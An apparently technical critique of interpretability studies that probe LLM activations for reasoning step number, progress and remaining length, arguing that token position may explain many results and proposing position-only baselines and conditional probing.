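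The third possibility is that different tokens tend to precede different markers. An activation starts out as the embedding of its own token, so a token that is typical of one step identifies that step from the start. The results for the final-answer marker, ####, may be an example. At layer 0, the probe for it was over 99% accurate in R1-Distill, 93% in the base model and 80% in Instruct. Sun and colleagues infer that training on reasoning moves the model towards a "termination" region at earlier layers, but R1-Distill may write the same distinctive token before #### in nearly every solution. Counting the tokens that precede #### would show whether it does.

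### Why Step 1 is a special case

The prompt printed in the appendix ends with "Solution:". If the model begins its answer with "Step 1:", as the prompt asks, that marker comes right after the last token of the prompt, and that token is the same for every question. Every later marker follows text the model has written, usually with a line break in between. Step 1 is also the only step that starts at t = 0 and the only one with no earlier step number to copy.

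The result at layer 0 fits this explanation well. The paper extracts all 33 activations per token, including the embedding, but numbers the layers in its results from 0 to 31, so layer 0 could be either the embedding or the output of the first layer.

If layer 0 means the embedding, the vector contains no information about context or position, because RoPE acts only inside attention. Identical tokens then have identical vectors, so accuracy above 99% is possible only if the token before Step 1 hardly ever precedes another marker. If layer 0 means the output of the first layer, one round of attention could have added context, but a fixed token before Step 1 is still the simplest explanation. In both cases, the result is possible without the model tracking steps.

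Some answers may open with a line break or an introductory sentence, and the paper does not list the tokens that precede "Step 1:". The paper's code is public, so anyone who reruns it can print those tokens. A new study could avoid the problem by leaving out Step 1, or by starting every answer with a fixed sentence that ends in the same token that comes before the later steps.

The paper describes each activation as the model's state after completing the previous step. Step 1 has no previous step, so its activation reflects the question and the instructions. Evidence for step tracking therefore has to come from the later steps.

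### How strong the evidence from depth is

Sun and colleagues argue that the activations would form one cluster if they encoded only that a marker was coming. Because the activations form separate regions for different step numbers, Sun and colleagues conclude that the model must represent more than the layout of its answer. This is a sound argument against the idea that the probes detect only an upcoming marker.

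The improvement with depth is stronger evidence. Information about the token itself is available from the first layer, so the base model's rise from 58% to nearly 100% on Step 5 must come from computation on the preceding text. The identity of the preceding token can't explain the results for the later steps, even if it explains those for Step 1.

However, position information also takes several layers to build up. In the model that Dong and colleagues examined, it had spread to all tokens by the seventh layer, and the Step 5 probe passes 90% at about the same depth. The two studies used different models, so this agreement may be a coincidence, but the position result still shows that separation by depth is not specific to steps. Copying an earlier numeral also requires attention, so it could produce a similar rise.

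The order in which the steps become separable is some evidence that token position explains the separation. A position signal like the one from the toy attention head becomes less precise as the text grows, which would make Step 5 harder to identify than Step 2. It is less clear why a copied 4 would be harder to use than a copied 1, although the head has more earlier numerals to choose from by then. The near-perfect accuracy in deep layers fits a copied number better than a position signal, so both may contribute.

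### What each control excludes

Shuffling the step labels at random lowered average accuracy to 59%. Like any control task, this rules out memorisation but not reliance on position t, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and position.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares its probes with controls that preserve position information. The probes predict whether patching an activation (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed, and patches from early positions succeed more often. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the label only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often patches from each position succeed. The paper subtracts each control's AUROC from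 the real probe's to measure what the activations add beyond position. In a study of step number, the second control would shuffle labels only among activations with about the same elapsed length.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on GSM8K worked on other material. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The "free-form" column is for GSM8K answers written without formatting instructions. Each figure is probe accuracy at the best layer.

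| Probe for | MATH-500 | MMLU | Free-form GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Step 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Step 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Step 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Step 5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Final answer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The probes' transfer to MMLU makes it unlikely that they depend on the vocabulary of school arithmetic. Activations from the two datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.54, so the probes still worked after a considerable change in content. But a probe that relied on position would also transfer, because position is present whatever the content.

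This kind of transfer is evidence against reliance on elapsed length only if the steps begin at different token positions in the new dataset. Suppose steps average 40 tokens in GSM8K and 50 in MATH-500. Step 2 then begins only 10 tokens later in MATH-500 than in GSM8K, but Step 5 begins 40 tokens later, where Step 6 would begin in GSM8K. A probe that relied on t would do well on the early steps and badly on the late ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 falls from 1.00 to 0.85 between Steps 2 and 5, which fits partial reliance on t, but later steps may also be harder to recognise in unfamiliar material. The average starting position of each step in each dataset would show how demanding the test was.

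The free-form answers are the paper's best evidence against copied step numbers as the explanation for the probes' accuracy. The Instruct model wrote 2,654 answers without "Step" markers, which were divided at natural boundaries such as paragraph breaks and sentence ends. Only 467 of these answers were numbered lists. The best-layer accuracy for Step 5 was 0.88 both with and without the markers. If the probes relied mainly on copied numerals, accuracy should have been lower without the markers.

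The baseline is again a problem for this comparison. The free-form answers averaged just over five segments, or about 6.25 activations including the final answer. If the test used all of them, always answering "no" would be about 84% accurate for Step 1 and at least as accurate for every later step. The transferred probes were 84%, 83% and 84% accurate on Steps 2, 3 and 4. In one of the formats without markers, the probe for Step 3 did best at layer 0, where it was 86% accurate even though the model has had little or no chance to use context by that point. The probes may detect something real, but these accuracies alone don't show that they do.

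The free-form test could also have shown whether the probe relied on absolute position. Its prompt was about 40 words shorter than the original, so every step began at a lower absolute position. A probe that relied on position would misclassify many steps as earlier ones. A confusion matrix, which lists how often each step is classified as each of the others, would show this shift.

An appendix comes closest to addressing position directly. The median solution has four steps in the Instruct model and six in the base model, yet probes trained on one variant work on the other. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the geometry follows reasoning progress and not absolute position. But Step 3 could begin at token 80 in both models, since the number of steps after it doesn't affect where it begins. The probes' labels are also absolute step numbers, so the start of Step 3 has the same label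 whether it falls halfway through a solution of four equal steps or a third of the way through one of six. Successful transfer is therefore better evidence that the geometry follows step number or elapsed length than that it follows progress.

The three variants also descend from the same pretrained weights, so they probably share much of their handling of position. The transfer between them is weaker than the text suggests. According to the paper, the accuracies averaged over layers mostly exceed 0.90, but only 17 of the 36 values in its table do, and only 2 of the 18 for Steps 3, 4 and 5.

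Two other controls do concern length, but in an experiment that predicts whether the final answer will be correct. A classifier given only the number of steps reached an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for features of the trajectory. The trajectory features still reached 0.85 when correct and incorrect solutions were balanced for length. These controls are useful checks on the prediction of correctness, but they don't test step identity, because correctness is a property of the whole trace, while the step number changes within it.

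The paper, including its eight appendices, never compares the step probes with a predictor that sees only position. Jeong and colleagues made that comparison for types of reasoning operation and found that activations predicted every type better than position did, so a claim can still hold after being tested against such a baseline.

### The large distance between Steps 1 and 2

Sun and colleagues also measured how far the activation moves from one marker to the next. They used the final layer of the Instruct model on GSM8K and reported three transitions.

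| Transition | Euclidean, correct answers | Euclidean, incorrect answers | Cosine, correct answers | Cosine, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Last step to final-answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The first movement is about twice as long as the movement between the last two steps. It probably runs from the end of the prompt to the end of a sentence the model wrote, so both the token and the kind of text around it change. The movement between the last two steps connects two tokens that both come at the end of a step. The greater length of the first movement therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model's state changes most at the start of the reasoning.

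The gap comes mainly from differences in direction, and differences in norm explain little of it. If every activation had a norm of 135, the cosine distances for correct answers would give Euclidean distances of about 162, 83 and 113, close to the reported values. A cosine distance of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees, and one of 0.19 to about 36 degrees.

Gradual drift with position could also make early movements larger. With a 150-token prompt and 40-token steps, the toy attention head's weight on the sink falls by 0.056 between the starts of Steps 1 and 2, but by only 0.026 between the starts of Steps 4 and 5. The ratio is also about two to one, although other prompt lengths would give other ratios.

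The distance from Step 2 to Step 3 would help separate these explanations. If it is already close to 80, the large first movement comes mostly from leaving the prompt. If the distances shrink gradually across steps, drift with position or a real slowing of the reasoning becomes more likely. This can be checked with the activations already collected.

The comparison between correct and incorrect answers is less exposed to this problem, because both groups start from the same prompt. Their first movements are almost equal in length, but the last two are about 5% and 12% shorter in incorrect answers. A similar pattern appears among solutions with exactly four steps, so the number of steps does not explain it, though the number of tokens in the last steps still might.

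### An isolated first step in geometry problems

In *GeoMathCode*, Zhang, Dai and Freitas (2026) found a similarly isolated Step 1 in a different family of models. They built a collection of geometry problems whose solutions alternate between written reasoning and Python code that draws a diagram, and examined Qwen3.5-9B before and after training on these solutions. They followed the approach of Sun and colleagues but read the activation at the step marker itself. In both versions of the model, Step 1 occupied its own region across layers, while the later steps converged on a shared region. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Step 1 has a special role in understanding the problem and setting it up.

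If the token read at each step is the same word and does not include the step's number, the token's identity can't explain Step 1's isolation. But the marker for Step 1 follows the prompt, whereas every later marker follows a block of code. The gap in position is also much larger than in GSM8K, because the sequences average 3,020 tokens and most solutions have only three or four steps. The paper reports no control for position.

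The convergence of the later steps is consistent with the probe results. Zhang, Dai and Freitas used principal component analysis (PCA), which plots activations along the few directions in which they vary most. If most of that variation is between Step 1 and the other steps, smaller differences among Steps 2, 3 and 4 may not appear in the plot, even though a trained probe could find them. Repeating the PCA without Step 1 would show whether the later steps separate.

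The paper also reports the average Euclidean distance from each activation to the centre of its step's cluster. This distance grew with layer depth, which the paper attributes to more diverse reasoning in later layers. But activation norms also rise with depth, as *The Tell-Tale Norm* found in several Qwen3 models, and if every activation doubles in length, a cluster becomes twice as wide without changing shape. Separating greater diversity from greater length would require repeating the measurement on normalized activations.

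## Telling step number from progress and remaining length

Unlike the step number t, relative progress (t/T) and remaining length (r = T − t) depend on the final length T. A model could therefore represent the current step without representing how much of the trace is left. Sun and colleagues trained their probes to predict step numbers but then drew a conclusion about progress. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, also conclude that "models internally track thinking progress".

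Token position also confounds measurements of progress and remaining length. Within one trace, the total length T is constant, so each token raises progress, t/T, by 1/T and lowers the remaining length, r, by one. A probe that reads only the position t therefore correlates perfectly with both (negatively with r). Even if a probe's estimates match the true remaining length throughout a single trace, that is no evidence that the model anticipates the length.

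### Two traces read at the same token

Evidence of anticipation has to come from differences between traces at the same token position t. For example, a study could compare activations at t = 100 in two traces with 40-token steps, one ending at token 200 and the other at token 400.

| Quantity at t = 100 | 200-token trace | 400-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| Step index | 3 | 3 |
| Relative progress | 50% | 25% |
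| Remaining length | 100 | 300 |

A probe that reads only t must give the same estimate for both traces. If it predicts that 200 tokens remain, it is off by 100 tokens for each. A probe that reliably gives a higher estimate for the longer trace must be using some information about T.

That information could come from the prompt. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe can predict the number of reasoning tokens from activations on the question alone. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) similarly probes for response length in the activations that produce the first token. A length forecast made before the first token, combined with a count of the tokens since, would distinguish the two traces at t = 100 even if nothing in the model's reasoning changed the forecast. A claim that the model tracks its progress therefore needs a comparison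 with a predictor that uses both t and the prompt.

Pooling all the tokens makes position look more like anticipation. Over the 600 tokens of the two traces, the best predictor that uses only the token position t explains 45% of the variance in remaining length. Its average error is 67 tokens, compared with 92 for the best constant guess. A probe can therefore beat a constant guess by a wide margin without any information that distinguishes the two traces.

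### Progress probes and long traces

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested whether activations encode progress through a trace. Three small reasoning models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and DeepScaleR-1.5B) each wrote one trace for each of about 25,000 maths problems from OpenR1-Math. The researchers labelled every token with the tenth of the trace it fell in and trained linear probes to predict that label from the activation. They excluded traces of more than 16,000 tokens from training and tested the probes on them separately.

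The best Qwen3-4B probe, from a middle layer, chose the right tenth 35.9% of the time on traces of ordinary length and 21.2% on the long ones, compared with 10% for random guessing. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the labels "can partly reflect token-position and expected-length information".

Position could in principle explain the whole in-domain result. If final lengths were spread evenly between 0 and 16,000 tokens, a classifier given only the exact value of t would choose the right tenth about 40% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real lengths have a different distribution and a linear probe may not recover t exactly, but it makes 10% a poor baseline.

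The long traces make a better test because the same t corresponds to less progress in them. Token 8,000 is at least halfway through any trace of up to 16,000 tokens that reaches it, but only a quarter of the way through a 32,000-token trace. On that longer trace, the position-only classifier from the previous paragraph would place token 8,000 between 50% and 60%, assign everything after about token 13,000 to the last tenth, and get only 13% of the tokens right. On long traces, DeepScaleR's probes scored 13% to 14%, and the Qwen3 probes scored 19% to 25%. The Qwen3 scores leave more room for a signal that follows t/T, although the position-only classifier would also do better on traces only slightly longer than 16,000 tokens.

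A probe's accuracy may drop on long traces because activations after token 16,000 are unlike anything in the training data, so the drop does not prove that the probe relies on position. Scoring the first 16,000 tokens of those traces separately would help distinguish these explanations, since the training data covers those positions and only their relation to T has changed.

Adding activations from the end of the prompt slightly lowered the best Qwen3-4B probe's accuracy, to 34.8%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues suggest that the current activation already contains most of the information about progress, but the result doesn't show that information from the prompt is unimportant. Progress is the ratio t/T, and a linear probe can only add the prompt's contribution to the current token's. It cannot divide t by a forecast of T unless the activations encode both on a roughly logarithmic scale.

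### Baselines for written progress reports

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to write the percentage complete at intervals in the trace. They designed several baselines for these reports. The mean-length baselines divide t by the average length of finished traces, either across the whole evaluation set or for the given task. The previous-marker baseline extrapolates from the model's last report. If the model reported 30% at token 3,000, the implied final length is 10,000 tokens, so the baseline predicts 40% at token 4,000.

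The table gives the average error in t/T for the paper's most accurate model, a Qwen3-4B trained with some of its earlier reports hidden. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, used here without arithmetic.

| Predictor | Maths benchmarks | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reports | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| t divided by overall mean length | 0.270 | 0.091 |
| t divided by mean length for the dataset or task | 0.238 | 0.085 |
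| t divided by median length for the dataset or task | 0.275 | 0.061 |
| Extrapolation from the previous report | 0.168 | 0.157 |

On maths, the reports are more accurate than every baseline that uses average lengths, so they must contain some forecast of T for the individual trace. They are barely more accurate than extrapolating from the previous report, which suggests that the model revises its forecast little between reports, though small revisions could still add up over a long trace. On BBEH, t and a typical length for the task predict progress much better than the model does. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B did worse than a mean-length baseline even on maths, with an error of 0.281 against 0.226.

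These baselines use the true average lengths of the evaluation traces, which would not be known in advance, but they are still not the best possible predictors from t. Dividing t by one average length overestimates progress throughout a long trace, and a curve fitted to training data could correct for this.

The 35.9% result has no such baseline. The researchers did compare linear probes with the baselines on traces from the maths benchmarks, with mixed results. For Qwen3-0.6B on traces under 16,000 tokens, the six probes had errors of 19 to 30 percentage points and the four baselines had errors of 23 to 24. Three probes did better than the baselines and three did worse. On longer traces, the best DeepScaleR probe was slightly worse than the best baseline, but the best Qwen3-4B probe had an error of 13.7 points, while the baselines had errors of at least 36.7.

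The Qwen3-4B gap is large, but it comes from only 40 traces. It may also partly reflect a difference in data, because the baselines used average lengths from mostly short benchmark traces, while the probes were trained on OpenR1-Math. If OpenR1-Math traces are typically longer, even a probe that used only t would have made smaller errors than the baselines on the long benchmark traces.

Randomness in the final length accounts for little of the error. When the original Qwen3-4B finished the same partial trace eight times, the implied progress values differed from their average by only 0.027. A predictor with good information about the future could therefore achieve an error well below 0.162.

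### Predicting the number of tokens left

Merzouk and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict r itself. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets, two of which ask the model to count up or down. The probe reads the activations from all layers at one token and does not receive t as a separate input.

They compared it with two simpler predictors. One always predicts the dataset's median remaining length. The other, the exact countdown, uses a second probe to estimate T from the last token of the prompt, then subtracts one for every token written, so it uses both t and information from the prompt. The table shows the average error in tokens for five of the 20 combinations they tested.

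| Model and dataset | Constant median | Exact countdown | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Olmo, OpenThoughts-1k | 219.0 | 191.8 | 196.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 91.7 | 82.9 | 66.9 |

The probe beat the constant in all 20 combinations. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two and lost in five. Merzouk and colleagues interpret the 13 wins as evidence that activations later in the response add information beyond the initial estimate.

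However, one could build a better predictor than the countdown from t and the prompt, because the countdown ignores the fact that the response is still going. In the two-trace example, suppose the prompt-based estimate is 300 tokens for both. After token 200 only the longer trace is left, so its remaining length is certain, but the countdown still counts down from 300 and reaches zero 100 tokens too early. Its average error is 92 tokens, no better than a constant, while the best predictor that uses only t has an error of 67. A probe that decoded only t could therefore beat the countdown by 27%. In the ten wins on natural-language datasets, the actual margin was between 2% and 19%.

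The paper therefore shows that the probe often beats one simple predictor based on t and prompt information, but not that it beats the best such predictor. A fairer baseline would be a flexible regression that predicts r from t and the prompt-based estimate, fitted on the same training traces. The cached activations and estimates are enough to run it.

A control in the appendix also leaves position as a possible explanation. Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe on remaining lengths shuffled within each response, so it could learn a response's average remaining length but not where each token fell. On Llama and GSM8K, its error was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the ordinary probe. They conclude that the ordinary probe's advantage is "tracking by position and not knowledge of each completion's overall length". A probe that decoded only t would have the same kind of advantage.

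Even when the estimate is made from the prompt, much of its accuracy comes from surface features. The activation probe reduced the error in predicting T from 58.7 tokens to 42.3, and a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of that improvement, reducing the error to 50.5.

The probes also had trouble with datasets whose typical lengths differed from the training data. Llama's probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k, whose answers are much longer, had an error of 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 70.2 for a constant fitted to GSM8K. Across the three models, probes trained on natural-language datasets beat a constant fitted to the new dataset in 29 of 44 cases, but in only two of six when the new dataset was GSM8K. This would happen if the probes combined t with a typical T learned in training, although differences in content could also contribute.

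The best evidence that the probe's estimate depends on more than position comes from the word "Wait", which often marks a point where the model goes back to check its work. In Qwen3-4B's GSM8K responses, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at other tokens from similar positions. Since t increases by one in both cases, position alone can't explain the difference. But the comparison tokens were different words, and the probe may have learned that a lot of text usually follows "Wait", as the paper acknowledges. Comparing only "Wait" tokens at similar positions would show whether the estimate is higher when more text follows.

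### The effect of leaving out unfinished responses

Merzouk and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens and dropped any that were unfinished. For Llama, this removed less than 0.5% of responses for GSM8K, about 15% for MATH, and 31% to 37.5% for OpenThoughts-1k. Keeping those responses and treating the cutoff as their end would have trained the probe to underestimate remaining length.

But the exclusion strengthens the relationship between t and r. After it, a response that has reached token 900 can have at most 124 tokens left. If lengths were originally spread evenly from 0 to 2,048 tokens, the average remaining length at token 900 would be 574 tokens before the exclusion and 62 after it. A probe that uses only t would become much more accurate, although the model's activations had not changed. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' limit of 16,000 tokens has a similar effect on their in-domain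 results, since about a quarter of Qwen3-4B's evaluation traces were longer.

Excluding unfinished responses also tends to remove harder problems, and the results then don't show whether activations indicate that a response is about to overrun its limit, which is when a forecast of remaining length would be most useful. The simplest remedy is to raise the limit until few responses reach it. Otherwise, survival analysis, a family of methods for durations with unobserved ends, can include unfinished responses by treating their remaining length as at least the number of tokens left before the limit.

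### Aligning traces by relative progress

Traces have different lengths, so researchers often rescale each one to run from 0 to 100% before averaging them. The rescaling depends on T, which is unknown until the trace ends, and the resulting average mixes activations from different absolute positions. In the earlier example, the average at the 50% mark combines token 100 of one trace with token 200 of the other.

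This is especially a problem when the groups being compared differ in length. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measured how far the activation moves from one token to the next at each layer. After rescaling the responses, Furuya and Tanimura averaged the movements separately for correct and incorrect ones and plotted the difference as a heatmap. For Qwen3-0.6B on maths problems, the movements were generally larger in correct responses, especially near the end. The paper notes that reasoning models tend to write shorter traces on problems they solve correctly.

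Drift with position could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose every correct response has 4,000 tokens, every incorrect one has 12,000, and the movement shrinks by one unit per 1,000 tokens in both groups. At the 25% mark, the heatmap compares token 1,000 with token 3,000, a difference of 2 units. At the 90% mark, it compares token 3,600 with token 10,800, a difference of 7.2 units. The correct responses appear to have larger movements, and the gap grows towards the end, even though the two groups are identical at every token position they share. Furuya and Tanimura do not report how the movement changes with t. If it shrank mainly in the first few hundred tokens, the largest difference would appear near the start, and drift would be a poor explanation of their heatmap.

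Rescaling can also misalign the parts of a response. A 400-token final answer takes up the last 10% of a 4,000-token response but only the last 3.3% of a 12,000-token one. Between 90% and 96.7%, the heatmap therefore compares the shorter response's answer with the longer one's reasoning. Furuya and Tanimura limited most models to 16,384 tokens and do not say how they handled responses that reached the limit. If they counted these as incorrect, the right-hand edge of the heatmap compares finished responses with ones that were cut off.

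The paper checks the effect of length only for a summary score, which averages the movements over the whole response and gives more weight to layers where the activation changes most. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this score predicted correctness for Qwen3-4B with an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 from token count alone. The score still had some predictive power among responses of similar length, which suggests that it reflects more than length. The check doesn't show that the heatmap's late difference would also remain among responses of similar length.

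A better way to locate such a difference is to draw the heatmap twice, once counting tokens from the start and once counting back from the end. Comparing short and long traces can then show which measure of position the difference follows. Suppose a feature of the activations changes at token 100 of a 200-token trace. In a 400-token trace, it should change at token 100 if it follows elapsed length, at token 200 if it follows relative progress, and at token 300 if it follows remaining length.

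The same test applies to the claim in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (Rufail, Huang and colleagues) that activations follow a path that completes exactly one revolution over a reasoning chain, with a dominant frequency of one cycle per chain. If the angle represents relative progress, it should be 180 degrees at token 100 of the shorter trace and 90 degrees at token 100 of the longer one. The dominant frequency is weaker evidence, because steady drift with t is enough to produce it. A coordinate that rises in a straight line from the first token to the last has 61% of its variance at one cycle per trace, whatever the trace's length.

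Dependence on T also matters when a measure is used while the model is still writing. Furuya and Tanimura found that their score was already informative in the first 25% of a response and considered this favourable for online monitoring. But the 25% point is unknown until the response ends, so the relevant test would use a fixed number of tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) avoids this problem with a probe that uses only a window of recent sentences to classify whether a model has settled on an answer. The window is meant to avoid the position bias of pooling over everything written so far, but the activations inside it can still contain information about t.

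## Setting baselines that see only position

A position-only baseline predicts the step label from an activation's place in the trace, without using the activation itself. Its score shows how well a probe could do using position alone, which random guessing and majority guessing don't measure. The baseline also takes little compute, because its input is two or three numbers per activation instead of 4,096.

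### Fitting the baseline

For every activation, researchers need the step label, the elapsed length t, the prompt length P and the question the trace answers. They then split the data by question and train two classifiers on the same training examples, one using the position variables and one using the activations. They have to evaluate both on the same held-out examples with the same metric, and the class weights should match. Sun and colleagues gave both classes equal weight when they trained their probes, so a baseline for those probes should do the same.

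The baseline also has to be flexible. A logistic regression on t alone cannot pick out a middle step. On the toy traces, it separates Step 3 from the other four steps with an AUROC of 0.51, while a classifier that can give its highest scores to a middle range of t reaches about 0.98 with the same information. A study that used the first classifier as its baseline would credit the activations with almost everything that position explains.

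Bins are the simplest way to add flexibility. Each bin covers a range of t, and the classifier learns how common each step is in that range. The bins should be much narrower than a step. With 100-token bins, the average starting points of the first three toy steps (tokens 0, 40 and 80) all fall into the same bin. Splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, work better than bins at late positions that few traces reach. Decision trees split the data at thresholds, so they can combine several position variables and, for example, use a different threshold for t when the prompt is long. A weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is, so it is worth trying all three methods, choosing between them by cross-validation on the training data, and reporting the best one.

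### Choosing the position variable

A flexible baseline can still be weak if it uses the wrong measure of position. In the toy traces, Step 3 starts at a mean of 80 tokens with a variance of 200, and Step 4 starts at a mean of 120 with a variance of 300. If Step 3 is taken from one randomly chosen trace and Step 4 from another, the gap between their starts averages 40 tokens, with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22. Step 4 starts later in about 96% of such pairs, so elapsed length separates the two steps with an AUROC of 0.96.

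Absolute position also includes the length of each trace's prompt. If prompt lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the variance of the difference grows by 2 × 50² = 5,000, and its standard deviation rises to about 74. The AUROC falls to 0.71, even though the reasoning is the same.

| Position variable | AUROC, Step 3 against Step 4 |
|---|---|
| Elapsed length t | 0.96 |
| Absolute position p, prompt lengths with standard deviation 30 | 0.80 |
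| Absolute position p, standard deviation 50 | 0.71 |
| Absolute position p, standard deviation 100 | 0.61 |
| Relative progress t/T, every trace with five steps | over 0.99 |
| Relative progress t/T, traces with four to eight steps, equally common | 0.84 |

Suppose a probe recovers only t from the activations. Its AUROC is 0.96, which is 0.25 higher than that of a baseline that uses absolute position. All of this gain comes from position, though it could be mistaken for information about steps. This could happen in practice because a fixed marker usually separates the prompt from the response, and attention heads could use it to count from the start of the response.

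The remedy is to give the baseline t, P and p together. Any two determine the third, but a decision tree needs many splits to approximate a subtraction, so supplying all three helps.

Relative progress is a poor substitute for t when traces differ in their number of steps, as the last row shows. A study can still add the final length T to the baseline as an extra check. If a probe beats this stronger baseline, the result is more convincing, but losing to it proves little, because T is not known until the trace ends.

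### What a gain over position means

The comparison can take two forms. A study can subtract the baseline's score from the probe's, or it can train another classifier on position and activations together and ask how much better it does than position alone. *Conditional probing* (2021) works out the difference. Let H be the average cross-entropy of the best predictor in a chosen family, which measures how much uncertainty about the label remains. The conditional gain is

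H(step | position) − H(step | position and activation)

whereas subtracting separate scores gives

H(step | position) − H(step | activation)

In an invented example, half of the traces have steps of exactly 30 tokens and the other half have steps of exactly 60. Every trace has five steps, and the activation at the start of each step encodes only the trace's step length. The activation alone therefore gives no information about the step number. Position alone, counting from 0, identifies the step except at positions 60 and 120. Position 60 starts Step 3 in a trace with 30-token steps and Step 2 in a trace with 60-token steps, and position 120 starts Step 5 or Step 3, respectively.

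| Predictor | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 20% | 2.32 bits |
| Position alone | 80% | 0.40 bits |
| Position and activation | 100% | 0 bits |

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional gain from the activations is 0.40 bits, all the uncertainty that position left, but subtracting the separate scores gives −1.92 bits, which makes the activations look useless. With well-fitted predictors, subtraction can understate what the activations add but cannot overstate it, because a predictor given both inputs can always ignore one of them. If the activations alone clearly beat a good position baseline, they must add something; otherwise, researchers need the combined classifier to find out whether they do.

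The combined classifier can overfit because it has thousands of noisy activation coordinates alongside three useful position features. Its held-out performance may then drop even when the activations contain new information. Strong regularization helps, as does fitting the position model first and passing its predictions to the combined classifier as an extra input. *Conditional probing* keeps the two classifiers comparable by giving the position-only classifier a vector of zeros in place of the activation.

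The example also shows why a gain over position is not yet evidence that the model tracks steps. The activations raised accuracy from 80% to 100%, yet they contained only the pace of the trace, not a step count. In real traces, pace might show up as a terse or wordy style. A copied step numeral or the typical wording of a conclusion would also produce a gain, as would position itself if the baseline used the wrong variable or too inflexible a curve. After this test, a study can claim only that the activations help identify the step in some way that its position variables do not capture.

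### Position and wording as baselines for reasoning operations

Jeong and colleagues ran a position-only test, although their labels were types of reasoning operation, not step numbers. They divided each trace into 50 equal intervals and represented each span of text as a list of 50 zeros and ones marking the intervals it occupied. A logistic regression predicted the operation from that list. They also trained classifiers on the words in each span. The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight operations, with activations averaged over the tokens of each span.

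| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The paper also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when positives are rare. Chance is about 0.125 with eight equally common labels. Position alone scored 0.27 to 0.31, and the activations scored 0.64 to 0.74. By either measure, the activations add a good deal of information beyond relative position.

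The words-only column shows how much of the gap between position and activations might come from vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-7B, a word classifier closes almost four fifths of it. Jeong and colleagues ran the word and position baselines separately. A classifier given both would be harder to beat and would be the natural baseline for a study of steps, because wording and position both change along the trace.

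The position baseline has one advantage and one handicap. A long span occupies more intervals than a short one, so the list also reveals how much of the trace the span takes up. But the intervals measure only relative progress. Extracting the givens probably happens within the first few dozen tokens whatever the length of the trace, and elapsed length would capture that more sharply. (The paper also tests its probes within five separate stretches of the trace, which is a form of position matching.)

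These scores don't show how well position would predict step numbers. Position predicts arithmetic poorly because arithmetic can occur almost anywhere in a solution. But Step 4 always comes after Step 3, and in the toy traces t separates the two with an AUROC of 0.96. A step probe that scored 0.94 would be well above Jeong and colleagues' baseline but below the 0.96 from t alone, which is the appropriate baseline for step numbers.

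### Control tasks adapted to position

A control task can test for position too, if the researcher designs the false labels to preserve position information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method to find out whether probes were learning grammar or memorising words. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

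A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on real tags, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on real tags, at 97.2%.

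ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy on the real task than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Position could mislead comparisons between layers in the same way, since the layer with the best step probe may just be the one where t is easiest to decode.

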